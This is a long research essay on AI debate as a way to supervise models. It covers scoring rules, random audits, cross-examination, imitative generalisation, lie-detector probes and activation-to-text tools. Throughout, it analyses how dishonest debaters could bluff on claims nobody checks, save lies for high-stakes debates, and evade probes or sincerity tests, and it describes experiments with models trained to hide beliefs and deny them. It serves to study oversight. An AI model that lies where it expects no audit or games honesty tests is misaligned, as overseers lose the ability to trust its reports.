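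The same person would have much more trouble as the prover. Suppose they know by intuition that conservation of energy will work better than forces on a problem, but have no argument for it. The estimator might have the same intuition and could still give the answer a 0% chance of being true. That would take away the prover's starting reward, and the prover would have no subclaims to expose the lie with. The prover can therefore lose despite having a correct intuition that the estimator shares, if neither can break it down into claims the judge can check.

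The estimator can also support a claim without giving reasons, by assigning it a high probability. This is safer than accepting unargued support from the prover, because the estimator is agreeing with its opponent. It has a reason to agree only when it would do worse by rejecting the claim.

In this protocol, the judge doesn't have to believe either debater's intuition, because the debate ends with a claim that the judge decides on its merits. The estimator's intuitions affect its own score and change which subclaims are worth examining for the prover.

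### Which true arguments still lose

The protocol protects soundness by giving up some completeness. Suppose trainers set the rewards for a ρ of 4 and three levels, so an honest prover with a suitable argument earns at least 0.0039. If the only argument for a true answer is made of chains of ten claims, the estimator can reject the answer by expressing 0.1% doubt about each claim at the bottom level. The prover then earns only 0.001. Trainers could instead set the rewards for a ρ of 10, but that would lower an honest prover's guaranteed payoff to 0.0001, which would be harder to tell from noise.

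Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an acceptable drawback, as Li and colleagues do for fragile arguments. The prover also needs only one stable argument, so training might teach it to look for one. In code review, for example, the author could supply enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if the reviewer is unsure about each test.

Barnes praised the mathematics in comments below the 2025 post but said that the protocol did not solve the original examples. In her view, the hard part was accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. Soundness was never the difficulty, since a judge can always ignore arguments that might be obfuscated. She therefore thought the result should not greatly change people's views about whether obfuscation is a problem, and that the paper's title, which refers to avoiding it, was "a bit misleading".

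Barnes was commenting on the older version, and understood its definition of stability to rule out any argument in which errors accumulate. The corrected definition is less strict, because a chain of ten has a ρ of 10 and can still earn something. But her main objection still applies. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater's proof that factors exist relies on a series of steps that must all be right, so the estimator can attack it by casting a little doubt on each one.

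Barnes thought this might turn out well if obfuscated arguments are rare in practice or if honest debaters can usually find short, stable arguments. She thought the honest players in her experiments might have done better if they had used more independent lines of evidence. Otherwise, researchers might find a protocol that accepts long, delicate arguments when the debaters understand them well enough to spot any flaw quickly. Even that protocol would leave out anything a model knows but can't support with an argument people understand.

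Independent evidence makes an argument more stable because a few mistakes can't overturn it. For the older version of the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that a stable argument exists whenever the claims at the bottom have enough independent evidence. Their construction takes majority votes, following John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell even with three pieces of evidence.

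It may be even harder when the evidence is a matter of taste or experience. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, suggested testing the protocol on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof was more natural or clear. Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for such a judgement would look like.

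Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might have debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This would help with precise arguments that debaters can write out in full, but not with an intuition that has no proof and no independent evidence.

### An attempt to train it

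The theorem shows that good strategies exist and that the rewards favour them, but not that training will find them. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models on the whole protocol, in which training did not find them. Two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, debated reading-comprehension questions about passages often several thousand words long, with larger models as the judge.

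Guan and Hou updated the estimator every training round and the prover every fifth round, much as the theory recommends. Training still consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that a debate can have the right incentives and still be hard to learn, and they don't think the small size of the models fully explains the failure.

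This is weak evidence against the protocol itself. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained it by penalising the squared difference between its estimate and the truth, instead of giving it the opposite of the prover's reward. They also used the uncorrected 2025 version of the protocol. Their experiment does show that trainers can't assume a model will learn the estimator's role just because the proof shows that a good estimator exists.

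### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes what such an argument would need if trainers relied on debate. The requirements include a solution to obfuscated arguments, good input from human judges, and exploration guarantees, which are assurances that training tries enough strategies to avoid getting stuck on bad ones.

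According to the sketch, debate rewards the right behaviour if all of these hold. Trainers would then have to keep training the system while people use it, so that its behaviour continues to follow those rewards. Even then, the conclusion covers only low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is disastrous. This restriction fits prover-estimator debate, which promises good results only on average across questions.

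Prover-estimator debate would help meet the first requirement, but only for questions with stable arguments, and it still needs good human input. Charlie Steiner, a reader of the 2025 post, imagined judges who always find negatively worded claims improbable. A prover could word its subclaims to exploit this, and the estimator would lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for giving inconsistent figures. Irving agreed that systematic bias could break the method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list it as an open problem, along with the possibility that debaters could hide information in the wording of subclaims.

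Irving doesn't see such gaps as a reason to give up on alignment. He debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky said that current human institutions probably couldn't align superintelligent AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

But he also told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate, which he helped develop, doesn't contradict this, because its theorem covers only provers that can break their answers into stable subclaims. Irving described a harder test in the interview, which is to model an AI system with a collection of superhuman heuristics and prove that people could reliably supervise it. He said researchers currently can't do this, even in a toy setting.

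## Can a debater's record or cross-examination justify trusting an intuition?

In prover-estimator debate, a prover can lose even though its answer is right and its opponent shares the intuition behind it. To credit such a prover, a judge would need evidence about the prover itself, because the claim comes with none. People often judge experts this way. A patient who can't follow a doctor's reasoning may still trust the doctor because earlier diagnoses were right, or because the doctor's answers stay consistent under questioning.

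### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when people should trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied its successes, such as those of fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

Both accept Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation cues a memory that supplies the answer. This can work only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

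Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell that babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. They met both conditions, because sick babies show early signs and the nurses had seen many sick babies. By contrast, someone who predicts the price of a single stock, or political events many years away, has almost no reliable cues to learn from.

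People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted, and his record would have looked excellent.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, whatever its quality, so flimsy and repetitive evidence can make a person very sure. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt that he knew how each would perform. He still felt this way after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. A debater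 that honestly reports 90% confidence may therefore be right much less than 90% of the time.

Expertise tends to be narrower than a job title suggests. Auditors may be skilled with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A judge would therefore need a debater's record on the same kind of question as the one in dispute. That record may be hard to get, because people would mostly use debate on questions whose answers they can't learn another way.

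### Forecasting, where records exist

Forecasting is a field in which people and AI systems do have records. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests in which they give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. When the answer is known, Metaculus compares the two teams. If the event happened, the bots' score against the professionals is

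100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. A forecaster gains about that much by giving 80.2% instead of 80% to something that then happens, and the difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

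Metaculus takes several precautions that a record of a debater's intuitions would also need. In the spring 2026 contest, it hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It also picked the bot team using questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot that got onto the team by luck was still tested on new questions. It threw out 30 of the 327 questions for bots and scored the rest.

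Even a careful record takes a long time to become informative. In the spring comparison, the bots were 1.25 points behind over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. A debater that was right on 90 of 100 simple true-or-false claims probably has a true accuracy between roughly 84% and 96%.

A good average can also hide weak areas. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

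A good record in forecasting contests justifies some trust in a forecaster who gives no reasons, because contestants do better only by being more accurate. A debater, however, wants to win the verdict, so its forecasting record shows what it can predict but not whether it will report its real prediction when that would hurt its case.

When the debaters are two copies of one model, they also have the same record. If the model's intuitions are right 90% of the time, the honest copy and the dishonest copy can both cite that figure truthfully. The judge learns that the model has good intuitions, but not which copy is actually reporting one.

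### Lying only where nobody will check

Suppose a judge tracks how often debaters' unargued claims turn out to be right. Two models each make 1,000 such claims, and people later check 900 of each model's claims. The honest model always reports its intuition and is right on 810 of the 900. The dishonest model does the same on those 900, but says whatever helps it win on the other 100. Both have a record of 90%, so the judge can't use the record to decide which model to trust on the 100 unchecked claims, where the judge has no other evidence.

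A dishonest model can exploit a good record only if it can tell which claims people will check, but that is often easy. People can readily check arithmetic, quotations and a forecast of next month's petrol price, but they may never check a judgement about which of two research plans is more promising. The model doesn't have to plan the deception. If trainers penalise only the false claims they can find, training rewards accuracy on claims they can check and persuasiveness on the rest.

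Kahneman and Klein's conditions are about whether an expert has a skill, so they don't solve this problem. A dishonest debater may have an excellent intuition about the question and report the opposite.

A model can also build a good record and then exploit it. If the judge gives more weight to debaters with long records of accuracy, a lie is most persuasive after many true statements, so a debater would do best to save its lie for the debate where winning matters most.

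### Random audits

Trainers can make their checks harder to predict by choosing claims at random. The calculation below is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature on debate.

Suppose that a debater gains *G* when the judge accepts an unargued claim. After the debate, trainers investigate the claim with probability *a*, however much work that takes. If they find that it is false, the debater loses the gain and pays a penalty *F*. A debater that knows its claim is false can expect

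(1 − *a*) × *G* − *a* × *F*

This is negative, so bluffing loses on average, when

*a* > *G* / (*F* + *G*)

Trainers need to audit just over 10% of claims if the penalty is nine times the gain, and more than half if the penalty only equals the gain.

That threshold deters claims that the debater knows are false. A debater may also guess, and a guess that has a 50% chance of being true is still worth making at a 10% audit rate. The table shows the average reward for a claim when *G* is 1 and *F* is 9:

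| Chance that the claim is true | 10% audited | 20% audited | 50% audited |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% (a bluff) | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Trainers can use the audit rate to set how reliable an intuition must be before it is worth stating. At a 50% audit rate, a debater should stay silent unless its intuition is more than 80% likely to be right. The judge doesn't have to detect sincerity, because the debater's reward depends only on how likely the claim is to be true, whether or not the debater believes it.

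*G* has to include everything the debater gains from having the claim accepted. One false leaf can support a whole false tree, so a single accepted claim may be worth the entire debate, and a penalty set at nine times the value of a minor point would be much too small. Audits also have to detect false claims, so if investigators recognise only half of the ones they examine, trainers need to audit twice as many claims.

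The random choice of claims to audit must come after the debater has spoken, and every kind of claim must have a real chance of selection. Audits therefore work for claims that are slow or expensive to check, but not for those that are impossible to check. Barnes and colleagues could have settled their dispute about the two water pipes by building them. Engineers could spend a month finding out whether a rewritten program is easier to maintain. But nobody could find out what Plato ate for lunch on a particular day. A debater that can recognise such claims knows they will never be audited.

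Claims about the distant future are also hard to audit, since the answer may arrive long after training ends. Even where audits work, they improve a debater's habits without protecting the judge from any particular lie. At a 10% audit rate, nobody checks nine out of ten of the claims the judge relies on. This may be acceptable for routine work but not for a decision in which one false claim could be disastrous.

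### Scoring stated probabilities

An audit can also determine whether a debater's stated confidence was accurate. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a liar claims 99.99% confidence when the honest figure is 98%. If only wins count, the liar wins 98% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano's solution is to train debaters to get the highest average score instead of the most wins, and to calculate the score with a proper scoring rule. This is a rule under which a speaker gets the best average score by stating what it actually believes. One such rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome. This is how the two compare:

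| Outcome | How often it happens | Liar's score minus honest debater's score |
|---|---:|---:|
| The claim is true | 98% | +0.02 |
| The claim is false | 2% | −5.30 |

On average, the liar scores about 0.086 less than the honest debater. Over 50 such claims, it would typically gain about 1 point from the 49 true ones and lose 5.3 points on the false one. Saying 99.999% would lower the liar's average score further, so debaters no longer have a reason to keep claiming higher confidence. Metaculus uses the same kind of logarithm when it compares teams.

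The rule can also reward a debater's hunch that something is wrong somewhere. Suppose the liar claims both A and B, and the honest debater knows that exactly one of them is false but not which. If the honest debater gives each claim a 50% chance, it seems to allow that both could be true. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters answer each question assuming the liar's earlier answers were right. The honest debater can then say that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely if A is true.

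But nobody can calculate the score until someone finds out whether the claim is true. If the judge decides this by impression, debaters score best by predicting that impression. A claim that nobody settles gets no score, so a debater can exaggerate its confidence in that claim without penalty.

Trainers could settle some of the claims through random audits. If they score only 1% of the claims, the honest figure still gives the best average score, but the average loss from saying 99.99% falls from 0.086 to 0.00086 per claim. If sounding sure also helps persuade the judge, even a tiny benefit from that would outweigh the loss. The fix therefore works best when the score is the debater's whole reward, as Barnes and Christiano intended.

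### Questioning a saved copy

When there is no outcome to check, a judge can still look for contradictions. Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination into their debates to stop liars from changing what their words meant. A debater can ask a question of up to 200 characters about something its opponent said earlier, instead of making an argument. A copy of the opponent, saved right after that statement, answers within the same limit. The copy has no access to anything that happened later, including which part of the argument the other debater attacked.

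In the debate about primes, the dishonest debater claimed that there were two "between 5 and 10". If this range includes 5, the claim is true, since 5 and 7 are both prime, but the two parts of the range overlap and the total is wrong. If it excludes 5, the parts don't overlap, but the claim is false. When questioned, the saved copy of the dishonest debater must choose a meaning without knowing which will be safer. If it always gives the same answer, the honest debater knows which part of the argument to attack, and if its answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

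Barnes and colleagues suggested letting a debater ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If a liar's copy contradicts its story 30% of the time, ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing a contradiction. But if an honest debater's copy misspeaks 5% of the time, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one bad answer. Because the judge is told to assume that one side never lies or misleads, a single slip could badly damage the honest debater's case.

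Cross-examination could catch a careless bluff about experience. Suppose a debater says it has tried many physics problems and that forces worked better than conservation of energy. Its opponent could ask saved copies of the debater what kinds of problems it tried, and whether forces would still work better if the ball were heavier or the track were rough. If the debater made up the claim, the copies would have to make up these details too, and their answers might differ.

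A bluff with few details is harder to catch. "I just know" commits the debater to almost nothing, and every copy of the debater can repeat it. Barnes and colleagues propose barring a debater from using any claim it won't commit to under questioning. This rule stops evasion, but a debater can get around it by firmly asserting the claim and declining only to explain it.

Training might also teach a liar's copies to agree. Barnes and colleagues compare the situation to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, but they can't communicate secretly. Any method that helps a player match its teammate also helps the other team predict the move. Barnes and colleagues think this game has no equilibrium, and they worry that cross-examination could make training unstable for the same reason. But when a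 liar is bluffing about an intuition, being predictable does little harm, because the opponent may know exactly what the copies will say and still have nothing to check it against.

A sincere but false intuition passes cross-examination even more easily. An image classifier that relies on the background of a picture instead of the animal in it would make the same mistake each time someone asked, and so would every copy of it, so the answers would be consistent. Barnes and colleagues did not expect debate to work when a debater's explanation amounted to saying that it had evidence but didn't know why its claim was true, and they avoided such questions.

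Questioning can be more useful when it uncovers something that other people can check. Researchers interviewed the neonatal nurses about specific cases and identified the cues they had been using. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Further work with nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, which then became part of a training programme. But the nurses had no reason to mislead the interviewers, and they could remember individual babies, whereas a model may have kept only the general pattern.

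### Asking the same question again

A judge can also test an intuition without an opponent by asking the same question several times or in different words. Inconsistency is a source of error in human judgement. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. The researcher built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test results, then gave both the clinician and the model new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because the models applied the same weights every time.

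Recent work with language models also uses repetition. For the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus had each of its own bots forecast a question five times and submit a combined answer. This reduces random variation but can't remove an error that all five forecasts share. For the same reason, the consistency test Carro and colleagues used to identify models' beliefs could find stable opinions but not show that they were accurate.

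Having a model review its own judgement is a weaker check. Yin and colleagues found that Claude kept some verdicts even though it had spotted the fake citations behind them.

Suppose a judge tests an intuition by checking whether it stays consistent under rewording. To use made-up numbers, say that 95% of true intuitions pass, compared with 70% of false ones, and that the judge starts out thinking the intuition is 50% likely to be true. Passing raises that probability to 58%, and failing lowers it to 14%, so the test is much better at exposing false intuitions than at confirming true ones. If training teaches dishonest debaters to pass 95% of the time too, passing is no longer evidence that an intuition is true.

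### Experience as evidence in American courts

US federal courts have had to decide whether to let juries hear experts who ask to be taken at their word. Robert Joiner, an electrician who developed lung cancer, blamed it partly on chemicals called PCBs in the fluid he worked with. His experts relied on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses of PCBs, and on four studies of people that did not establish the link. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that the trial judge could exclude this testimony. Judges don't have to admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning the expert's say-so. Joiner's experts had credentials and data, but had not explained why results from injected mice would apply to an adult with much lower exposure.

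Courts do not require scientific studies, however. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The committee behind the rule's 2000 amendment wrote that experience alone can be enough, but that a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion. For example, a police officer can interpret code words in a drug deal by applying long experience of how dealers talk. The judge has to examine the expert's qualifications and methods if the other side objects, but need not make such findings otherwise, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025). Under this standard, a debater would have a good case for being heard if it could explain how its experience led to its intuition,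 as the officer does. Saying only that it had seen many similar problems would not be enough, even if the intuition was right.

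## Can the judge check where an intuition comes from?

Unlike an expert witness, a model often can't explain how its experience led to an intuition. But people can examine the model and its training data, so a judge may not have to rely on the debater's own account.

### Writing down what the data teach

Imitative generalisation, which Paul Christiano first called "learning the prior", tries to replace a model's intuition with a readable statement of what can be learned from its data. People judge whether the statement is plausible and whether it helps them predict cases with known answers. They then apply it to new cases, and a model learns to imitate their answers.

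Barnes explained the idea with the classifier whose training photos show every husky on snow. The people labelling new photos know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. Trainers search for the statement with the highest score:

score = ln(plausibility of the statement) + the sum, over all known photos, of ln(probability that people using the statement give the right label)

With 20 known photos and made-up figures, three candidates might compare like this:

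| Statement | Plausibility before seeing the photos | Probability of the right label on each photo | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 10 | 90% | −4.4 |
| If the bottom half of a photo is mostly white, it shows a husky | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | −11.3 |
| A husky is a dog with floppy ears | 1 in 5 | 50% | −15.5 |

The statement about floppy ears sounds most plausible at first, but it fits the photos badly. The statements about wolves and white pixels fit the photos equally well, so people can choose between them only by using their sense of how breeds work. Once the labellers have the winning statement, they can recognise a husky on grass.

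People would only need to judge a sample of the photos, mostly by saying which of two statements is more plausible, and models would learn to imitate those judgements across the whole dataset. This approximates what people would conclude if they could read all the data and apply Bayes' rule to it.

In the physics debate, trainers could look for a statement about which problems suit conservation of energy, and test it on problems with known solutions. The judge would then rely on that statement instead of a debater's "I just know". Barnes contrasts this with asking a model to explain its predictions, where nothing forces the explanation to match the reasoning behind the prediction. In imitative generalisation, people use the statement to make the predictions, so they predict badly if it leaves out something important.

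Barnes thinks debate could answer more questions with this method than without it. When a question depends on knowledge learned from data, debate alone would need an argument tree as large as the whole training dataset to do as well as debate with the method.

The main difficulty is that people may not be able to put useful knowledge into a readable statement. Dog breeds, for example, are easier to teach with pictures than in words. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photos from written instructions, which would have to explain how to find edges and shapes pixel by pixel. A neural network with labelled parts would be easier to use, because the person could look up whether the parts that detect pointy ears and a fluffy coat were active. But someone could label the snow detector "husky", and the mistake would not show up in the known photos. To catch it, people would have to notice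 that ears and fur had no effect on the detector.

People may also be poor judges of plausibility, especially for a statement made up of thousands of connected claims. Barnes replied that nobody has a better standard than the best judgement of people with AI help, since they could adopt a network's standard if they thought it was better. This is reasonable, but a dishonest debater could still propose a statement that fits every known case and gives the wrong answer to the disputed question. Only a sense of plausibility could lead the judge to reject it, and that sense is least reliable in fields the judge doesn't understand.

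A complete, readable account of a network would make the labelled version practical, but researchers don't have one. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms inside models, but it now prioritizes work likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### A sincere claim can still be false

A judge might settle for knowing whether a debater believes its own claim. Suppose a test of the debater's internal activity passes 95% of sincere claims and 10% of bluffs, and half of all unargued claims are bluffs. Out of 200 unargued claims, 95 sincere ones and 10 bluffs would pass, so a claim that passes is about 90% likely to be sincere.

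A claim that passes the test is less likely to be true than to be sincere. If the debater's hunches are right 90% of the time and its bluffs are always false, a claim that passes has about an 81% chance of being true (0.905 × 0.9). A perfect test could raise this to at most 90%, because it would reveal only what the debater believes.

The value of passing depends heavily on how many bluffs get through:

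| Share of bluffs that pass | Chance that a passing claim is sincere | Chance that it is true |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 66% | 59% |
| 95% | 50% | 45% |

When 95% of bluffs pass, the judge does no better than with no test at all.

The judge learns more by testing both debaters. Suppose they are copies of one model with the same hunch, so exactly one of them is sincere. Suppose also that the test's errors are independent. In 85.5% of debates only the sincere debater passes, and in 0.5% only the bluffer does, so when just one passes, the odds are 171 to 1 that it is the sincere one. The judge could then tell which copy is reporting the model's real hunch, which a shared track record can't show, though that hunch would still be wrong 10% of the time.

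### Lie detectors inside the model

Current tests are much less accurate than this, at least on lies that models learned in training. Many are probes, simple classifiers that estimate whether a model is lying from its activations, the numbers it computes internally. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested two probes and two other detectors on models prompted to lie and on models trained to lie.

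Cooney and colleagues first needed evidence that their trained models were lying. A model that has only learned to recite a false sentence, or has come to believe it, is not lying, because it doesn't believe the sentence is false. The researchers therefore trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief or aim and deny it when asked, and kept only the answers where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. One model believed its user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but said it didn't know the user's gender.

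Their measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it clears. Chance is 0.50. These are the medians for the detectors that did not read the models' written reasoning:

| What the detector used | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Activations during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations when the model answered "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
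| Answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 made both kinds of error at the same rate, it would pass 65% of sincere claims and 35% of bluffs. In the earlier example, a claim that passed would have just under a 59% chance of being true, compared with 45% without the test.

A language model that read the written reasoning did better, at 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in it. This approach may also become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

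The results for prompted lies were more encouraging. All four detectors tended to work better on the more capable of the 31 models. Cooney and colleagues still conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

They also found that small mistakes in setting up a detector can have large effects. An earlier study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. After they corrected how the study set its threshold, the probe caught 73.2%. For a judge who starts at even odds, the correction would lower the chance that a claim that passes the probe is sincere from about 96% to 79%.

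### Debaters as role-players

A debater assigned to the wrong answer is in some ways playing a role, and many probes work badly on role-playing models. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer basic factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an ordinary assistant. The same definition would suit debate, where the judge wants to know what the model would believe if nobody had given it a side.

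They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true answer as more truthful than a false one, so 0.5 is chance. Most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B when the true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from the characters. But a probe could score this well just by recognising the instructions to play a character. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character's instructions, the "did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it usually ranked the false answer as more truthful.

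One reason seems to be that many probes partly detect obedience. In another test, the researchers told the model to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. Nearly all the earlier probes tended to rank obedient wrong answers as more truthful than disobedient correct ones. A dishonest debater that follows its instructions to defend a false answer might look sincere to these probes for the same reason.

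von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on examples where the instructions demanded a wrong answer. It scored 0.98 even when both answers followed the character's instructions. This is a large improvement, but the questions covered simple facts that the models clearly knew. The researchers expect that other misleading patterns remain, and a debater's hunch about an unfamiliar problem would probably be harder to test.

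### Turning internal activity into text

A probe gives the judge only a score. A tool that described a model's internal activity in words might also show why the model reached its view, for example that the husky classifier relied on snow. This would help the judge assess whether the intuition was true as well as whether the debater was sincere.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool of this kind. One copy of a model turns an activation into a short text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

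Anthropic tested the tool on a model trained to have a hidden motive. Automated auditors found the motive less than 3% of the time without the tool and 12% to 15% of the time with it, so most of the audits still failed. The tool's texts also suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. A judge would want to see unspoken beliefs like these.

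The texts can also be wrong. In one case, the tool reported that a conversation contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. People can catch this kind of error by reading the conversation, but they have no similar way to check a statement about the model's reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations.

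*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which researchers started the tool's training from entirely implausible statements. The tool reconstructed activations almost as accurately as usual, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't establish that the text is true.

The tool writes hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation, so using it on every part of a long debate would take too much computation. A debater could instead choose one of its opponent's claims for inspection, much as players in the cat-or-dog game could reveal one pixel. But Anthropic looks for themes across many explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods, so a single explanation would be weak evidence. Lindsey writes that the worry about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to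 improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

### Why training can wear out a test

Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors on models trained to evade them. If trainers reward debaters for passing a sincerity test, training will strengthen anything that helps a claim pass. A debater might stop bluffing, as the trainers intend, or it might keep bluffing while its internal activity changes until its bluffs no longer resemble the lies used to build the test. More claims would then pass, which would look like progress, but the test would no longer detect bluffs.

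Each debater could also learn to believe whichever answer it has to defend. Both would then pass even a perfect test of whether they believe their answers, so the test wouldn't help the judge tell which answer was right.

Trainers could keep the test out of the reward and use it only to audit finished models. This puts less pressure on the test, but discarding every model that fails still applies some. Suppose 80 of 100 candidate models bluff, and the test passes 10% of those and 95% of the honest ones. Eight bluffing models and 19 honest ones pass, so about 30% of the models the trainers keep are bluffing.

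### Comparing two intuitions without opening them

A judge could also test whether an intuition makes accurate predictions, without looking inside the model or asking why it works. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies a learner who must choose the more accurate of two opaque models. Two powerful provers help the learner, and at least one is honest. In the motivating example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking one prediction means making the proteins and imaging them.

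Their main theorem covers models whose answers are simply right or wrong. Except with a small probability that the learner can choose in advance, the selected model satisfies

error of the selected model ≤ (1 + ε) × error of the better model

The selected model's error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's, and the learner can set ε as close to zero as it likes. If the better model is wrong on 1% of cases and ε is 0.1, the selected one is wrong on at most 1.1%. The learner needs to check the truth only once. The amount of communication grows with 1/ε² and with a fixed power of *d*, the number of bits needed to describe a case. When some errors are worse than others, the factor is 3 + ε instead of 1 + ε.

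Suppose two yes-or-no models cover about a trillion cases (*d* = 40) and disagree on only 40 of them. On those 40, model A is wrong 10 times and model B 30 times, and both are right everywhere else. Cases picked at random would almost never reveal the difference. The protocol finds it in three steps:

1. The provers identify the cases where the models disagree. The learner checks their count by halving, as in the debate about primes, and after 40 rounds a single case is left to check.
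2. The learner picks random positions in the list of disagreements, and the provers supply the cases at those positions. The same halving method exposes a prover that supplies the wrong case.
3. The learner asks both provers for the true answer to each case in the sample. The first time they differ, it checks that answer itself, finds out which prover lied, and believes only the other from then on.

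With 20 random draws from the 40 disagreements, A would come out ahead about 99% of the time.

This could let a judge use an intuition without a supporting argument. In the physics debate, each debater could submit its heuristic as a model that predicts whether energy or forces will work better on a given problem. The judge would compare the heuristics on problems where they disagree, and need to work out only one of those problems to expose a lying debater.

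Canetti and colleagues note that their methods and goals are very different from debate's. Some of their assumptions would also be hard to meet. The one-check version requires provers that can look up the truth about any case. Without them, the learner has to check the whole sample. With the published settings, that is more than 20,000 cases for an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. As with random audits, someone must also be able to find the truth about whichever case comes up.

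Finding the disagreements can take the provers exponential time. With 300 bits per case, there are more possible cases than atoms in the observable universe. Under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol with this kind of guarantee can avoid the problem. If the protocol allows a small fixed amount of extra error, the provers need to examine only a random sample of cases, but the learner may miss rare differences between the models.

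The result also only compares the two heuristics. If one is wrong on 40% of problems and the other on 45%, the protocol may select the better one, but the judge should not rely on either. Even a heuristic that is rarely wrong may be wrong about the question under debate.

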